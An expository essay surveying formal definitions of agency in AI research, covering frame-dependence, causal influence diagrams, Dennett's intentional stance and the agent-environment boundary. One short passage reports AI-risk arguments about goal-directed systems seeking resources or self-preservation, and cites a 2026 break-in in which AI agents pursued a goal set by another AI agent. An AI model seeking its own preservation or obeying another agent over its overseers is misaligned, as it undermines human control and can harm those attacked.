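# Frame-Dependent and Causal Definitions of Agency in Formal AI Research

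## What is an agent, and why is it hard to say which systems are agents?

An agent is a system that acts to bring about outcomes it aims at. People and animals are the standard examples. Economists also treat firms as agents, and computer scientists have recently begun applying the word to software. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) reserves it for systems that keep running and accumulate experience, act autonomously, pursue goals, and cope with surroundings that nobody has fully modelled for them. Biologists, philosophers and cognitive scientists have long argued over what agency consists in, mostly in words. More recently, researchers in two branches of AI have tried to define it mathematically: reinforcement learning, which studies systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical score, and causal modelling, which studies what changes when somebody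 alters one variable and leaves the rest alone. They want a definition that would let an investigator calculate, or test by experiment, whether a system is an agent and how strongly it pursues a goal.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's puzzle of what principle determines whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency. Intuitively, a rock is not an agent, but a thermostat is harder to judge. Goals alone don't settle the question, because anything that produces an output can be described as having one. A rock on a slope can have the "goal" of rolling down it or, as Abel and colleagues add, of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the "goal" of setting the room to 20°. Because such a description is always available, it can't distinguish agents from other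 systems.

Requiring an object to be good at reaching its supposed goal does not separate agents from non-agents either. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping water, but it is not an agent.

Researchers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if the heater began to cool the room. An existing thermostat would carry on as before, so on their account it is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers a similar case in which the thermostat is connected to an air conditioner and keeps the air conditioner running as the room gets colder. Levine still places the thermostat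 at the low end of a scale of agency, with chess engines and human beings further up. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classifies the thermostat as a "delegated system" rather than an agent, because it compares the temperature with a setpoint but cannot appraise what is significant.

Observing the thermostat for longer might not settle the disagreement. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that behaviour can mislead in both directions. A thermostat looks purposeful but merely reacts, while a brain whose body cannot carry out its intentions looks inert but keeps its full capacity for agency. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, find no consensus on the threshold at which a self-organising or goal-directed system becomes an agent. They also warn against attributing agency wherever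 an observer can identify a preferred state, since flames, hurricanes, thermostats and living cells all show stable or recurrent behaviour.

### Four conditions

Abel and colleagues work from a list of four conditions, all of which a system must meet:

1. It has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
2. It is the source of its own action. A bird flapping its wings qualifies; a wall falling to a wrecking ball does not.
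3. It has a goal or norm that regulates its dealings with the environment.
4. It adapts, in the sense that it selects its outputs in response to its inputs so as to pursue that goal.

On this list agency is a yes-or-no matter, though Abel and colleagues leave room for a graded version.

Abel and colleagues' list is based on *Defining Agency*, an influential 2009 cognitive science paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. They objected that existing definitions relied on words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal" that needed defining just as much. Their own list has three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry (being the active source of what passes between system and environment) and normativity. Their full definition also includes adaptation. It defines an agent as a self-sustaining organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with the environment and thereby helps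 to sustain itself. Abel and colleagues make adaptation a separate condition.

Barandiaran and colleagues test the conditions on cases that fail just one of them, which shows what each contributes. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but no norm of hers governs them, so they are not actions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warming satisfies the kitten's norm of staying within the temperatures at which it can live, but the mother is doing the warming. A cell may benefit from passive osmosis, but its organisation does not drive the process. A bacterium that swims towards food, with its metabolism controlling the swimming, meets all the conditions.

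Being the source of an action turns out to be the awkward condition. Energy will not serve as the criterion, because a gliding bird takes most of its energy from the wind and is still flying somewhere. Statistical influence does little better: someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it are physically almost alike for all but a split second. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causation, which they write as

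$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S).$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ the state of the environment, $Q$ the conditions under which they affect each other, and $p$ some part of those conditions. The equations for $S$ and $E$ have the same form, so they don't identify either one as the actor. The asymmetry comes from $\Delta p = H_T(S)$, which means that during some interval $T$ the system's own state changes that part of the conditions. For example, the diver's muscles change the conditions from standing on a cliff to free fall, after which gravity moves the diver.

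Barandiaran and colleagues also require that the system itself generate its boundary and its norms, whereas Abel and colleagues describe an observer choosing the boundary. Neither list requires a living organism. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is not necessary for agency, but is sufficient when circumstances call for active regulation. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk uses their criteria to ask whether a human joined to a machine, or a group of people, could be an autonomous agent.

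### Policies, rewards and causal graphs

The formal proposals rest on a small stock of concepts, most of which a thermostat can illustrate.

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside the agent that it interacts with. Its chapter on *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, which usually includes a robot's own motors even though they are inside its body. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, such as "heat on below 20°, off otherwise". A reward is a number that scores how things are going at each step, such as the gap between the room's temperature and 20°, multiplied by minus one. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected total reward.

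A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its defining assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A room fits if its temperature ten minutes from now depends only on its temperature now and on whether the heater is running. Often the agent cannot see the state directly (the thermometer may be noisy). In Levine's formulation, the policy is then $\pi(a \mid h)$, a rule for choosing action $a$ given the whole history $h$ of observations and actions.

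None of this distinguishes agents from other things, because whoever writes down the decision process has already decided which component makes the decisions. One could also write down a decision process for the rock, with one available action and any reward, and the rock's only policy would be optimal.

Causal modelling starts further back, with variables that nobody has yet labelled as decisions. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow stands for direct influence and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use the example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set it off, and the alarm in turn affects whether the security company calls. To turn the graph into a causal model one adds, for each variable $X_i$, the probability of its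 values given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then the product

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i).$$

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. It can change what lies downstream of the variable but nothing upstream. In Levine's example, seeing smoke makes fire more likely, but making smoke with a smoke machine does not. In symbols, $P(\text{fire} \mid \text{smoke}) > P(\text{fire})$, but $P(\text{fire} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{smoke})) = P(\text{fire})$, where "do" marks the intervention.

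An influence diagram is a graph of this kind in which some variables have special roles. Decision nodes stand for choices, utility nodes for what the decision maker wants to be high, and chance nodes for everything else. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat (decision) to improve the user's fitness (utility). The best recommendation depends on the user's physical activity (chance), which the system cannot measure, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker (also chance). An arrow into a decision node shows what information is available when the choice is made. The model gives probabilities for the chance and utility nodes but does not specify how the decision is made. A policy $\pi$ specifies this, and the best policy maximises the expected sum of the utilities, $\mathbb{E}[\sum U \mid \pi]$. *Agent Incentives* (2021) notes that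 arrows in influence diagrams need not be causal in general. Diagrams whose arrows must be causal are called causal influence diagrams.

In another example from *Agent Incentives*, a system chooses political or apolitical posts, the posts affect a user's opinions, and both affect how often the user clicks. Once somebody specifies the policy for choosing posts, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model and the decision becomes another variable with causes and effects. The same recommender can therefore be drawn correctly with or without a decision maker. This raises the puzzle about the rock again, because we need to know what justifies drawing a decision node. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues say that a causal graph can represent what Dennett calls the physical stance, and an influence diagram the intentional stance.

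### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of physics to the thing's physical constitution. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The intentional stance works on people almost all the time. It also works on chess computers, to some extent on thermostats, and even on lightning, which an electrician described to Dennett as wanting to find the best way to ground. Dennett claims that having beliefs and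 desires is nothing more than being a system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions.

Dennett considers the objection that the intentional stance works even on a lectern. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because we could already make that prediction without the stance. But observers differ in what they can already predict, so what the test excludes may depend on who is observing. An engineer can do without the intentional stance for a thermostat, and Martians with perfect physics could do without it for us. Dennett replies that observers are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He argues that Martians who computed every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an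 order would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

That is a good reply to the Martians, but it leaves open how much predictive gain is enough, and over which rival method of prediction. Several of the formal proposals try to answer these questions. Kenton and colleagues offer their causal definition as an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it. They read a 2018 proposal by Orseau and colleagues as another interpretation of the same idea. That proposal looks for behaviour that can be described more briefly by using an objective function. The computer scientist John McCarthy doubted that so much precision was needed. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he argued that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that demanding a verdict for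 every conceivable state of the world destroys them without justification. If he was right, a definition that gives no clear answer for thermostats may still be usable for robots.

### What hangs on the answer

Some arguments about the risks of AI depend on treating an AI system as a goal-directed agent. Kenton and colleagues give the usual ones, that a system that competently pursues a goal may go wrong in situations its designers did not anticipate, and that it may seek resources or its own preservation because these help with almost any goal. An old objection is that the goals belong to the software's operator and not to the software. Levine accepts this for calculators and compilers but not for current AI agents. Levine cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents took up a goal that another AI agent, not a human, had given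 them. Relational critics object to calling any single system an agent, because they think agency lies in relations among people, things and institutions. Both sides can use formal work that defines agency relative to a choice, because whether a system counts as an agent can change with the choice, but once someone has made the choice, calculation or experiment can settle the question.

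## What does it mean to say that agency depends on a frame?

In February 2025, Abel and colleagues argued that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame. The term comes from physics. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train but moving at 200 km/h relative to the track, so "how fast is she moving?" has no answer until we choose a frame. On their view, "is this thermostat an agent?" is incomplete in much the same way. Their frame is a set of four commitments, one for each of their conditions for agency.

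| Condition | What the frame must supply | What Abel and colleagues claim |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A line between what is inside the agent and what is outside | Nearly all agents admit many plausible boundaries, and key quantities can change with the choice |
| Source of action | A reference object, such as a set of causal variables | There are cases in which one plausible set of variables yields an agent and another does not |
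| Goal | A principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones | For nearly all input-output systems, the verdict depends on an arbitrary reference point |
| Adaptation | A decision about which changes in behaviour count | Many input-output systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another |

"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" defines agency as meeting the last three conditions once someone has fixed a boundary. The paper concludes that if each condition depends on a prior commitment, agency does too.

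"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" illustrates the problem of drawing an agent's boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what she is doing with it. The paper also points out that the causal test of Kenton and colleagues can identify the source of action only among variables that somebody has already chosen. Its claim about goals is based on the fact that any behaviour fits some goal, so an investigator needs an extra principle to rule out the silly ones.

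Abel and colleagues call their argument "purely philosophical". They leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof that agency depends on one to later work, though they suspect that the building blocks already exist. They also expect their conclusion to hold if the definition of agency changes, but they support this with an example rather than a general argument. Barandiaran and colleagues merge the goal and adaptation conditions into one, and Abel and colleagues argue that the merged condition is just as frame-dependent.

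### When does a fixed rule count as adaptive?

Whether a thermostat with the rule "heat on below 20°, off otherwise" adapts depends on what counts as adaptation. If any change of output in response to an input counts, it adapts every time the room crosses 20°. If only a change in the rule counts, it never adapts, because the same reading always produces the same output. Abel and colleagues make this point about policies in general. They quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in *On the Definition of Adaptivity* (1963) that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to. Monash University's lecture notes for *FIT4012 Evolutionary Simulation and Synthesis* also make adaptivity depend on an observer, who chooses the scale and granularity of description. The notes draw on a course by Ezequiel Di Paolo, who wrote *Defining Agency* with two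 co-authors.

For a general result Abel and colleagues turn to Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to say exactly what it is for an agent never to stop learning. In their notation an agent is simply a policy $\lambda$, which gives probabilities for the next action after each history $h$. A *basis* $\Lambda_B$ is any non-empty set of policies. A *learning rule* $\sigma$ picks one member of the basis after each history. The basis *generates* the agent if some learning rule reproduces its behaviour exactly, that is, if

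$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h) \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ that can occur.}$$

The agent then behaves as if it were searching through the basis, switching from one member to another as it gains experience. It *reaches* the basis if, after some history, it behaves like a single member forever. A continual learner, relative to a basis, is an agent that the basis generates but that never reaches the basis.

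Whether the thermostat counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. Suppose the basis has two members, "always on" and "always off". The thermostat switches between them whenever the room crosses 20°, and it never settles on either as long as the room could always cross 20° again, so it is a continual learner relative to this basis. Now suppose the basis contains every fixed rule that turns the latest reading into "on" or "off". The thermostat's own rule is one of them, so it has reached the basis from the start and is not a continual learner relative to it.

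Theorem 3.1 of the 2023 paper generalises the first half of this example. For any agent $\lambda$ in any environment, there are infinitely many bases that generate $\lambda$ without containing it. The proof starts by numbering the histories that can occur. One base agent copies $\lambda$ on the even-numbered histories and does something different on the odd ones, and a second base agent does the reverse. A learning rule that always picks whichever of the two is currently copying $\lambda$ reproduces $\lambda$ exactly. Dividing the histories among any larger number of base agents gives further bases. The second half of the example needs a separate, easier result from the same paper, which is that an agent that belongs to a basis reaches it. Together these results let us describe any policy either as switching between behaviours or as sticking to one.

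I̶t is doubtful that this amounts to a theorem about adaptation.

The construction still applies if the thermostat's switch jams and the heating stays on whatever the temperature. The jammed thermostat counts as switching between a base agent that heats only on even-numbered histories and another that heats only on odd-numbered ones. Yet it ignores all its inputs, so it fails Abel and colleagues' own condition of adaptation. The theorem involves no goal or reward. It also assumes that at least two actions are available, so it doesn't cover a rock unless somebody describes the rock as having an alternative action.

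Abel, Precup and colleagues argue, for two reasons, that their definition is not empty even though it depends on a basis. They conjecture that any definition involving learning and convergence will need some arbitrary reference object. They also argue that the choice of basis is not arbitrary in practice, because computing resources and the problem being solved constrain it. For example, someone who builds a neural network of a given size has chosen all the possible settings of its weights as the basis, and the training method is the learning rule.

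Saying that an agent "never stops learning" can be useful even though the description is relative to a basis. Abel, Precup and colleagues tested two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each state. Both searched the same basis of policies, but one kept its learning rate constant and the other let it shrink to zero. The environment switched at random among ten grid worlds with different walls and rewards, with a probability of 0.001 at each step. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward on average, which is unsurprising, as the researchers say themselves.

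### How far do the premises reach?

Four of the six researchers who wrote the 2023 paper also co-wrote the 2025 one. In 2023 they defended the choice of basis as not arbitrary in practice, yet in 2025 Abel and colleagues describe the commitments in a frame as arbitrary and write that the agency of any system is relative to them. Their premises are weaker than this conclusion. They claim only that two choices of causal variables disagree in some cases, and their claim about adaptation covers "many" systems rather than all.

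It helps to write $A(x, f)$ for the statement that system $x$ counts as an agent in frame $f$. One reading of frame-dependence is that a verdict on agency must always specify $f$. Another is that the verdict on every system changes with the frame:

$$\forall x \; \exists f, f' : \; A(x, f) \neq A(x, f').$$

The premises establish only the first reading. If even one system gets different verdicts in different frames, a general test for agency has to take the frame as an input. But the verdict on some other system might be the same in every frame, so the second reading doesn't follow. Similarly, in physics, observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two distant events came first, so in general one must name a frame to say when things happened. But if a light signal could have travelled from one event to the other, all observers agree on the order.

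If every frame is admissible, no system is an agent in all of them. Anyone can choose a frame whose basis includes the system's own policy. In that frame the system doesn't count as adapting, and failing one condition is enough to disqualify it. Finding a frame in which a rock is an agent is harder, because the rock must meet every condition, including those on goals and adaptation, in the same frame. If investigators may combine commitments freely, the loosest version of each might be enough, but Abel and colleagues don't show this.

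Agency might depend less on the frame if only reasonable frames were allowed. A driver who finds a road closed and works out another route seems to qualify as an agent whether we draw the boundary at her skin or around the car, and by any standard of adaptation except one that treats her entire repertoire as a single fixed rule. Whether she qualifies in every reasonable frame depends on what "reasonable" means, and Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Following Dennett, they suggest predictive or explanatory power as one candidate. The least supported part of their claim is that the choice of frame is arbitrary. If that principle worked, it would presumably rule out the basis that makes the jammed thermostat a learner, and the choice would no longer be arbitrary, though one would still have to state it.

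The four commitments may not all belong in a frame. Choosing a test for meaningful goals seems closer to deciding what a word means than to choosing a train or a track as a reference frame. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto, and we can explain that change without reference frames. If agency were relative only in that sense, it would be no more relative than any other disputed term. A boundary is more like a physical frame, but moving it may simply change which system we are asking about, as weighing a hiker with her rucksack does. Abel and colleagues concede that the boundary may seem different in kind from the other commitments, but reply that their argument doesn't depend on it alone. That leaves the choice of causal variables as their best example of a frame in the full sense, because different choices can yield opposite verdicts on the same physical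 set-up under the same test.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) gives an idea of what a formal frame could look like. It defines an agent relative to five explicit choices:

- what counts as outside the system;
- which large-scale patterns count as objects;
- how far ahead to look for the effects of an action;
- how long an object must remain stable;
- which policy maintains the objects.

With these in place, a system is an agent if it has states from which it can keep itself safe, its large-scale patterns hold together as objects, and its available actions make a difference outside it. Somebody must also choose what "safe" means. The paper denies that this relativity is "an arbitrary observer effect", arguing that the choices are part of specifying the level of description, and it compares systems only when the choices match. This is the weaker form of frame-dependence, under which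 a system can still count as an agent across a wide range of choices.

### Systems that draw their own boundary

In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something we ascribe to them. Barandiaran and colleagues take the first view, and their paper, published sixteen years before Abel and colleagues' argument, contains an objection to it. Abel and colleagues require only a boundary, but Barandiaran and colleagues require the system to define its own identity, and a boundary drawn by an observer does not meet that requirement.

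They grant that observers can divide the world up as they like. We might call a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp a "workplace", but no process binds these things together or separates them from the rest of the office. Physical forces hold a planetary system together and hooks link the parts of a clock, but an observer still has to decide what belongs to the clock "as a clock". A gas in a container does not set its own limits either, because the container imposes them from outside. They add that people usually call robots "agents" only because their parts move as a unit and the whole does something that a designer finds useful.

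A living cell's chemical reactions, by contrast, produce the membrane that encloses them, and the membrane keeps the reactions going. The cell also determines which features of its surroundings matter to it, since only some chemicals can affect it or help sustain it. Barandiaran and colleagues derive norms from the same organisation. The reactions must run in a certain way or the cell falls apart, so conditions can be good or bad for the cell itself, whatever an observer thinks of them. On this account, showing that people can draw many boundaries around a cell proves little, because the cell's own activity singles out one of them.

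They support the requirement with a regress argument. If a system is an agent only because an observer distinguishes it from its environment, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer, and so on without end. Abel and colleagues have a good reply, which is that a frame is a specification that nobody has to occupy. The sleeping passenger would be moving relative to the track even if no one were standing beside it, and a system could likewise satisfy the conditions relative to a boundary that no one had drawn.

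They could also reply that identifying self-production requires its own choices. A bee produces and repairs its own body, while a colony replaces its bees and rebuilds its comb over a longer period. Which of them defines itself as an individual seems to depend on the timescale and on which processes count as production. I think the intrinsic account holds up better here than it first appears to, because its defenders can say that the bee and the colony are both individuals. An investigator must say which one she is asking about, but her choice doesn't make either of them an individual.

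Designers draw the boundaries of today's software and most robots, so strictly requiring an agent to define its own boundary would exclude nearly everything that reinforcement learning researchers call an agent. This explains why Abel and colleagues would want a looser condition, but it doesn't show that the stricter one is wrong.

### A source of action inside the system

Some recent work tries to locate agency in a system's internal workings without requiring the system to produce its own boundary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* looks at what a system could do under different conditions, and suggests that systems have greater agency when their actions come from internal drivers rather than rigid external goals. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) also takes this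 approach. It criticises accounts that treat a system "as if" it had beliefs and goals, because predicting behaviour does not identify its mechanism, and because the verdict may vary with the level of agency that an observer assumes.

Their problem is where an action begins. One can trace a movement back from the muscles to motor neurons and then to the motor cortex, but there is no obvious place to stop. They want to stop at something that plays the role of "I", which they place at a higher level of description than individual neurons. The difficulty is that higher-level properties ordinarily cannot change unless the lower level changes too. Write $x$ for the lower-level state and $X = b(x)$ for the higher-level properties that it fixes. Leaving out inputs and other variables, even if $X$ appears in the law for $x$, one can substitute it away:

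$$x_{t+1} = p(x_t, X_t) = p(x_t, b(x_t)) = p'(x_t).$$

The higher level then does no work of its own.

Ohmura and colleagues avoid this by adding a sequence of symbols, $c$, that $x$ does not fix. The sequence specifies an equation that the higher-level properties should satisfy. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are two functions that neural networks compute, $c$ might specify that applying them in either order should give the same result, $XY = YX$. The gap between the two sides is an error, $\varepsilon$, which the lower level works to reduce. The symbols follow a law of their own, $P$. In simplified form,

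$$x_{t+1} = p\big(x_t, \varepsilon(c_t, x_t)\big), \qquad c_{T+1} = P(c_T).$$

When $P$ changes the symbols, the target changes, and the lower level starts moving towards the new target. This is how an action begins. The law $P$ corresponds to the "I". In this model, the important division is between two levels inside the system. The body and the environment both belong to the lower level, which many agents can share.

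The model is theoretical, and Ohmura and colleagues report no experiment. They acknowledge that it is not yet clear how a system would settle on meaningful goals or how a researcher could intervene on the symbols in a real brain. They also assume the distinction between system and environment rather than derive it, so their model still requires the first of Abel and colleagues' commitments.

The choice of variables also causes trouble. Ohmura and colleagues hold that the whole system is physical, so something physical, such as neurons or computer memory, must store the symbols. An investigator who counts that store as part of the lower level can write a single law for $x$ and $c$ together, and the second level disappears from the description. Ohmura and colleagues could answer that, even then, the symbols in their equations influence the lower level, while the lower level does not influence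 them. But few people would call the timer on a central heating system an "I", though it has the same one-way relation to the boiler. It switches the target temperature from day to night however warm the house is.

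## What changes when the boundary between agent and environment moves?

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and always commands its legs to move towards it. A faulty joint reverses the movement 10% of the time, so the mouse reaches the cheese on 90% of its attempts. Whether the mouse is doing as well as it could depends on whether the joint counts as part of the mouse.

If the joint belongs to the environment, the mouse's actions are its commands. A command to move towards the cheese gets the mouse there 90% of the time, and a command to move away gets it there 10% of the time. No policy can do better than 90%, so the mouse's policy of always commanding a move towards the cheese is optimal. If the joint belongs to the mouse, its actions are the movements its legs make. Its policy is then to move towards the cheese 90% of the time and away from it 10% of the time. Always moving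 towards the cheese would increase its expected reward by 0.1, if the reward is 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it.

One can also leave the joint outside the mouse but treat its failures as fixed in advance, as if listed somewhere in the environment. A mouse that could read the list would command a move away from the cheese whenever the joint was about to fail, and would never miss. The real mouse can't read the list, so it again falls 0.1 short.

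| Where the joint goes | The mouse's policy | Success rate | Best possible success rate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the environment | Always command "towards" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| In the mouse | Move towards 90% of the time, away 10% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| In the environment, with failures settled in advance | Always command "towards" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

The mouse does the same thing in every row, so its success rate stays the same and only the standard of comparison changes.

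### Drawing the line inside a game-playing program

Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that the same thing happens in ordinary reinforcement learning software. In a program that plays Atari games, for example, a pre-processing step shrinks the game's high-resolution screen, and a neural network uses the smaller picture to estimate how good each action is. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent receives small pictures, or as part of the agent, so that it receives large ones. We can also move the boundary much further back and count the computer's whole memory as the state of the environment. That memory includes the state of the pseudorandom number generator that supplies the game's apparent chance events, so the game becomes fully deterministic.

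The network's usual target is $Q^*(s,a)$, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays optimally afterwards. The boundary determines what the states are, so it affects $Q^*$. For example, suppose two large screens differ only in a detail that disappears when the program shrinks them, and each appears half the time. Pressing "fire" scores a point on the first screen and nothing on the second, and then the game ends. If the agent receives the large screens, $Q^*$ for "fire" is 1 on the first and 0 on the second. If it receives the small ones, there is a single state, and $Q^*$ for "fire" is 0.5.

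Jiang lists the quantities that depend on the boundary and identifies one that does not:

| Quantity | Meaning | Does it depend on the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| $V^\pi$, $Q^\pi$ | Expected reward from a given state, or from a given state and action, under a fixed policy $\pi$ | Yes |
| $V^*$, $Q^*$ | The same under the best policy | Yes |
| $\pi^*$, $v^*$ | The best policy, and its expected reward from the start | Yes |
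| Bellman operators | Rules that update a value estimate using the next reward and the estimate one step later | Yes |
| Bellman errors | How far an estimate is from its own update | Yes |
| $v^\pi$ | Expected reward of a fixed policy from the start | No |

The last of these is

$$v^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_t \;\middle|\; s_1 \sim d_0, \pi\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. To estimate it, one runs the system many times from its usual starting conditions and averages the rewards, which doesn't require a decision about what counts as a state. For the mouse, this is the 0.9 in every row. By contrast, $V^\pi(s)$ changes even though the policy is fixed, because it refers to a particular state. The invariance of $v^\pi$ assumes that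 everyone counts the same rewards.

### What Proposition 10 says

Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's Proposition 10 as showing that quantities such as the optimal policy depend on the boundary. The list above supports that claim, but it comes from Jiang's discussion, not the proposition. Proposition 10 is about whether data can confirm realizability, the assumption that $Q^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, the set of functions the learning program can represent. Many proofs that a learning method works rely on this assumption.

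The proposition concerns a learner that receives a fixed batch of independent data and can't interact with the environment. It holds that for some finite set $\mathcal{F}$ and constant $\epsilon$, no algorithm can be relied on to do noticeably better than a coin toss at determining whether $\mathcal{F}$ is realizable up to error $\epsilon$. More precisely, for any $\delta > 0$ and sample size $n$, an adversary can choose the data distribution so that no algorithm succeeds from $n$ samples with probability at least $1/2 + \delta$.

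The proof uses a prediction problem with no choice of action. Each input is drawn at random from a very large set and has a label of 0 or 1. In one version of the problem, a fresh coin toss decides the label each time an input appears. In the other, a coin toss fixes each input's label permanently in advance. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains a single function, which predicts 1/2 for every input. This is the correct average in the first version, but in the second it has a mean squared error of 1/4. Unless an input appears twice, the data from the two versions are indistinguishable, and the adversary can make repeats arbitrarily rare by enlarging the set of inputs.

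The two versions differ in the same way as the first and third descriptions of the mouse, in that chance operates either at the time or beforehand. An experimenter who could return to the same input repeatedly would soon see whether its label varied. But what counts as "the same" state depends on where the boundary is drawn. Restoring a game's entire memory also restores the random number generator, so the same chance events follow, whereas if the experimenter replays the earlier observations and actions, the chance events can differ.

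This choice can ruin a training method. Jiang discusses training a network to imitate a search procedure that restores the game's memory before each trial, as Guo and colleagues did in 2014. The procedure can in effect exploit chance events in advance, while the network sees only the screen. We can retell Jiang's extreme case with a coin. A player can spend most of the game making the coin more likely to land heads, and wins by calling it correctly at the end. A player who can see how the coin landed always wins, so has no reason to prepare. A second player, who can't see it, should prepare as thoroughly as possible and call heads, but learns nothing useful about preparation by watching the first, even though the first plays optimally.

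### Comparing a system with what it could have done

Jiang considers whether one boundary might be best for proving guarantees. A natural candidate treats all the pre-processing as part of the environment and keeps only the distinctions that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can make. But this boundary is sensitive to tiny changes in those functions. If we add a different tiny number to a function's output in each state, the outputs may distinguish all the states, which moves the boundary back to the original screen.

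Jiang's solution is to prove guarantees that refer to states and actions only through the values that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ assign to them, averaged over data from normal running. On any recorded step of a game, the program computes the same values wherever we draw the line. In the simplest case, with one action followed by one reward, the guarantee amounts to

$$v^{\pi_{\hat f}} \geq v^{\pi_{f^*}} - 2\sqrt{C\epsilon}.$$

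Here $\hat f$ is the function that the program learned, and $f^*$ is a function in $\mathcal{F}$ that predicts rewards correctly on average for the policies under consideration. Each $\pi$ is the policy of choosing whichever action the function in its subscript rates highest. The number $\epsilon$ now measures how far the prediction error of $\hat f$ is above the lowest achievable error, and $C$ is smaller when the data cover the relevant situations better. The learned policy is therefore compared with a policy that the program could represent, and no longer with the best policy relative to some boundary. Jiang proves a similar guarantee for one standard method of learning over many steps, but doesn't recommend giving up the older kind of analysis, which is mathematically easier.

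If we likewise compare the mouse only with policies that its brain could carry out using what its eyes provide, the best achievable success rate is 0.9 wherever we put the joint, and the shortfall disappears. But we then have to decide which alternatives were open to the mouse. A program's code determines what $\mathcal{F}$ contains, whereas for an animal we have to judge which parts could have behaved differently. That is close to the question the boundary was supposed to answer.

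Under the rule in Sutton and Barto's textbook, the environment includes whatever the agent can't change arbitrarily, so the joint is outside the mouse. Bohr's example of a person holding a stick shows why such a rule may not give a permanent answer. Bohr's point was that the stick can be part of the person's means of observing as well as of acting. A woman feeling her way across a dark room observes the floor through the stick. If she stops to check whether the stick has cracked, it becomes one of the things she observes, even though it hasn't changed. Abel and colleagues report that Anna Harutyunyan also discusses Bohr's example in her essay *What is an agent?* (2020).

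Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. If so, practice with the stick could move the boundary. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, depart further from the standard picture by treating the construction of states from observations as part of intelligent behaviour. They propose that this construction needs a principle besides maximising reward. They call this principle coherence, "a resonant coupling between the agent and the environment", but leave its full technical development to later work.

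Settling where the boundary lies doesn't determine which side is the agent. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), as in the work on continual learning, an agent is a policy, which takes a history ending in an observation and gives probabilities for the next action. An environment takes a history ending in an action and gives probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. By this definition, the mouse's surroundings are also an agent, whose "actions" are what the mouse sees. A definition that counts only the mouse as an agent needs a further condition, such as having a goal.

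### Markov blankets

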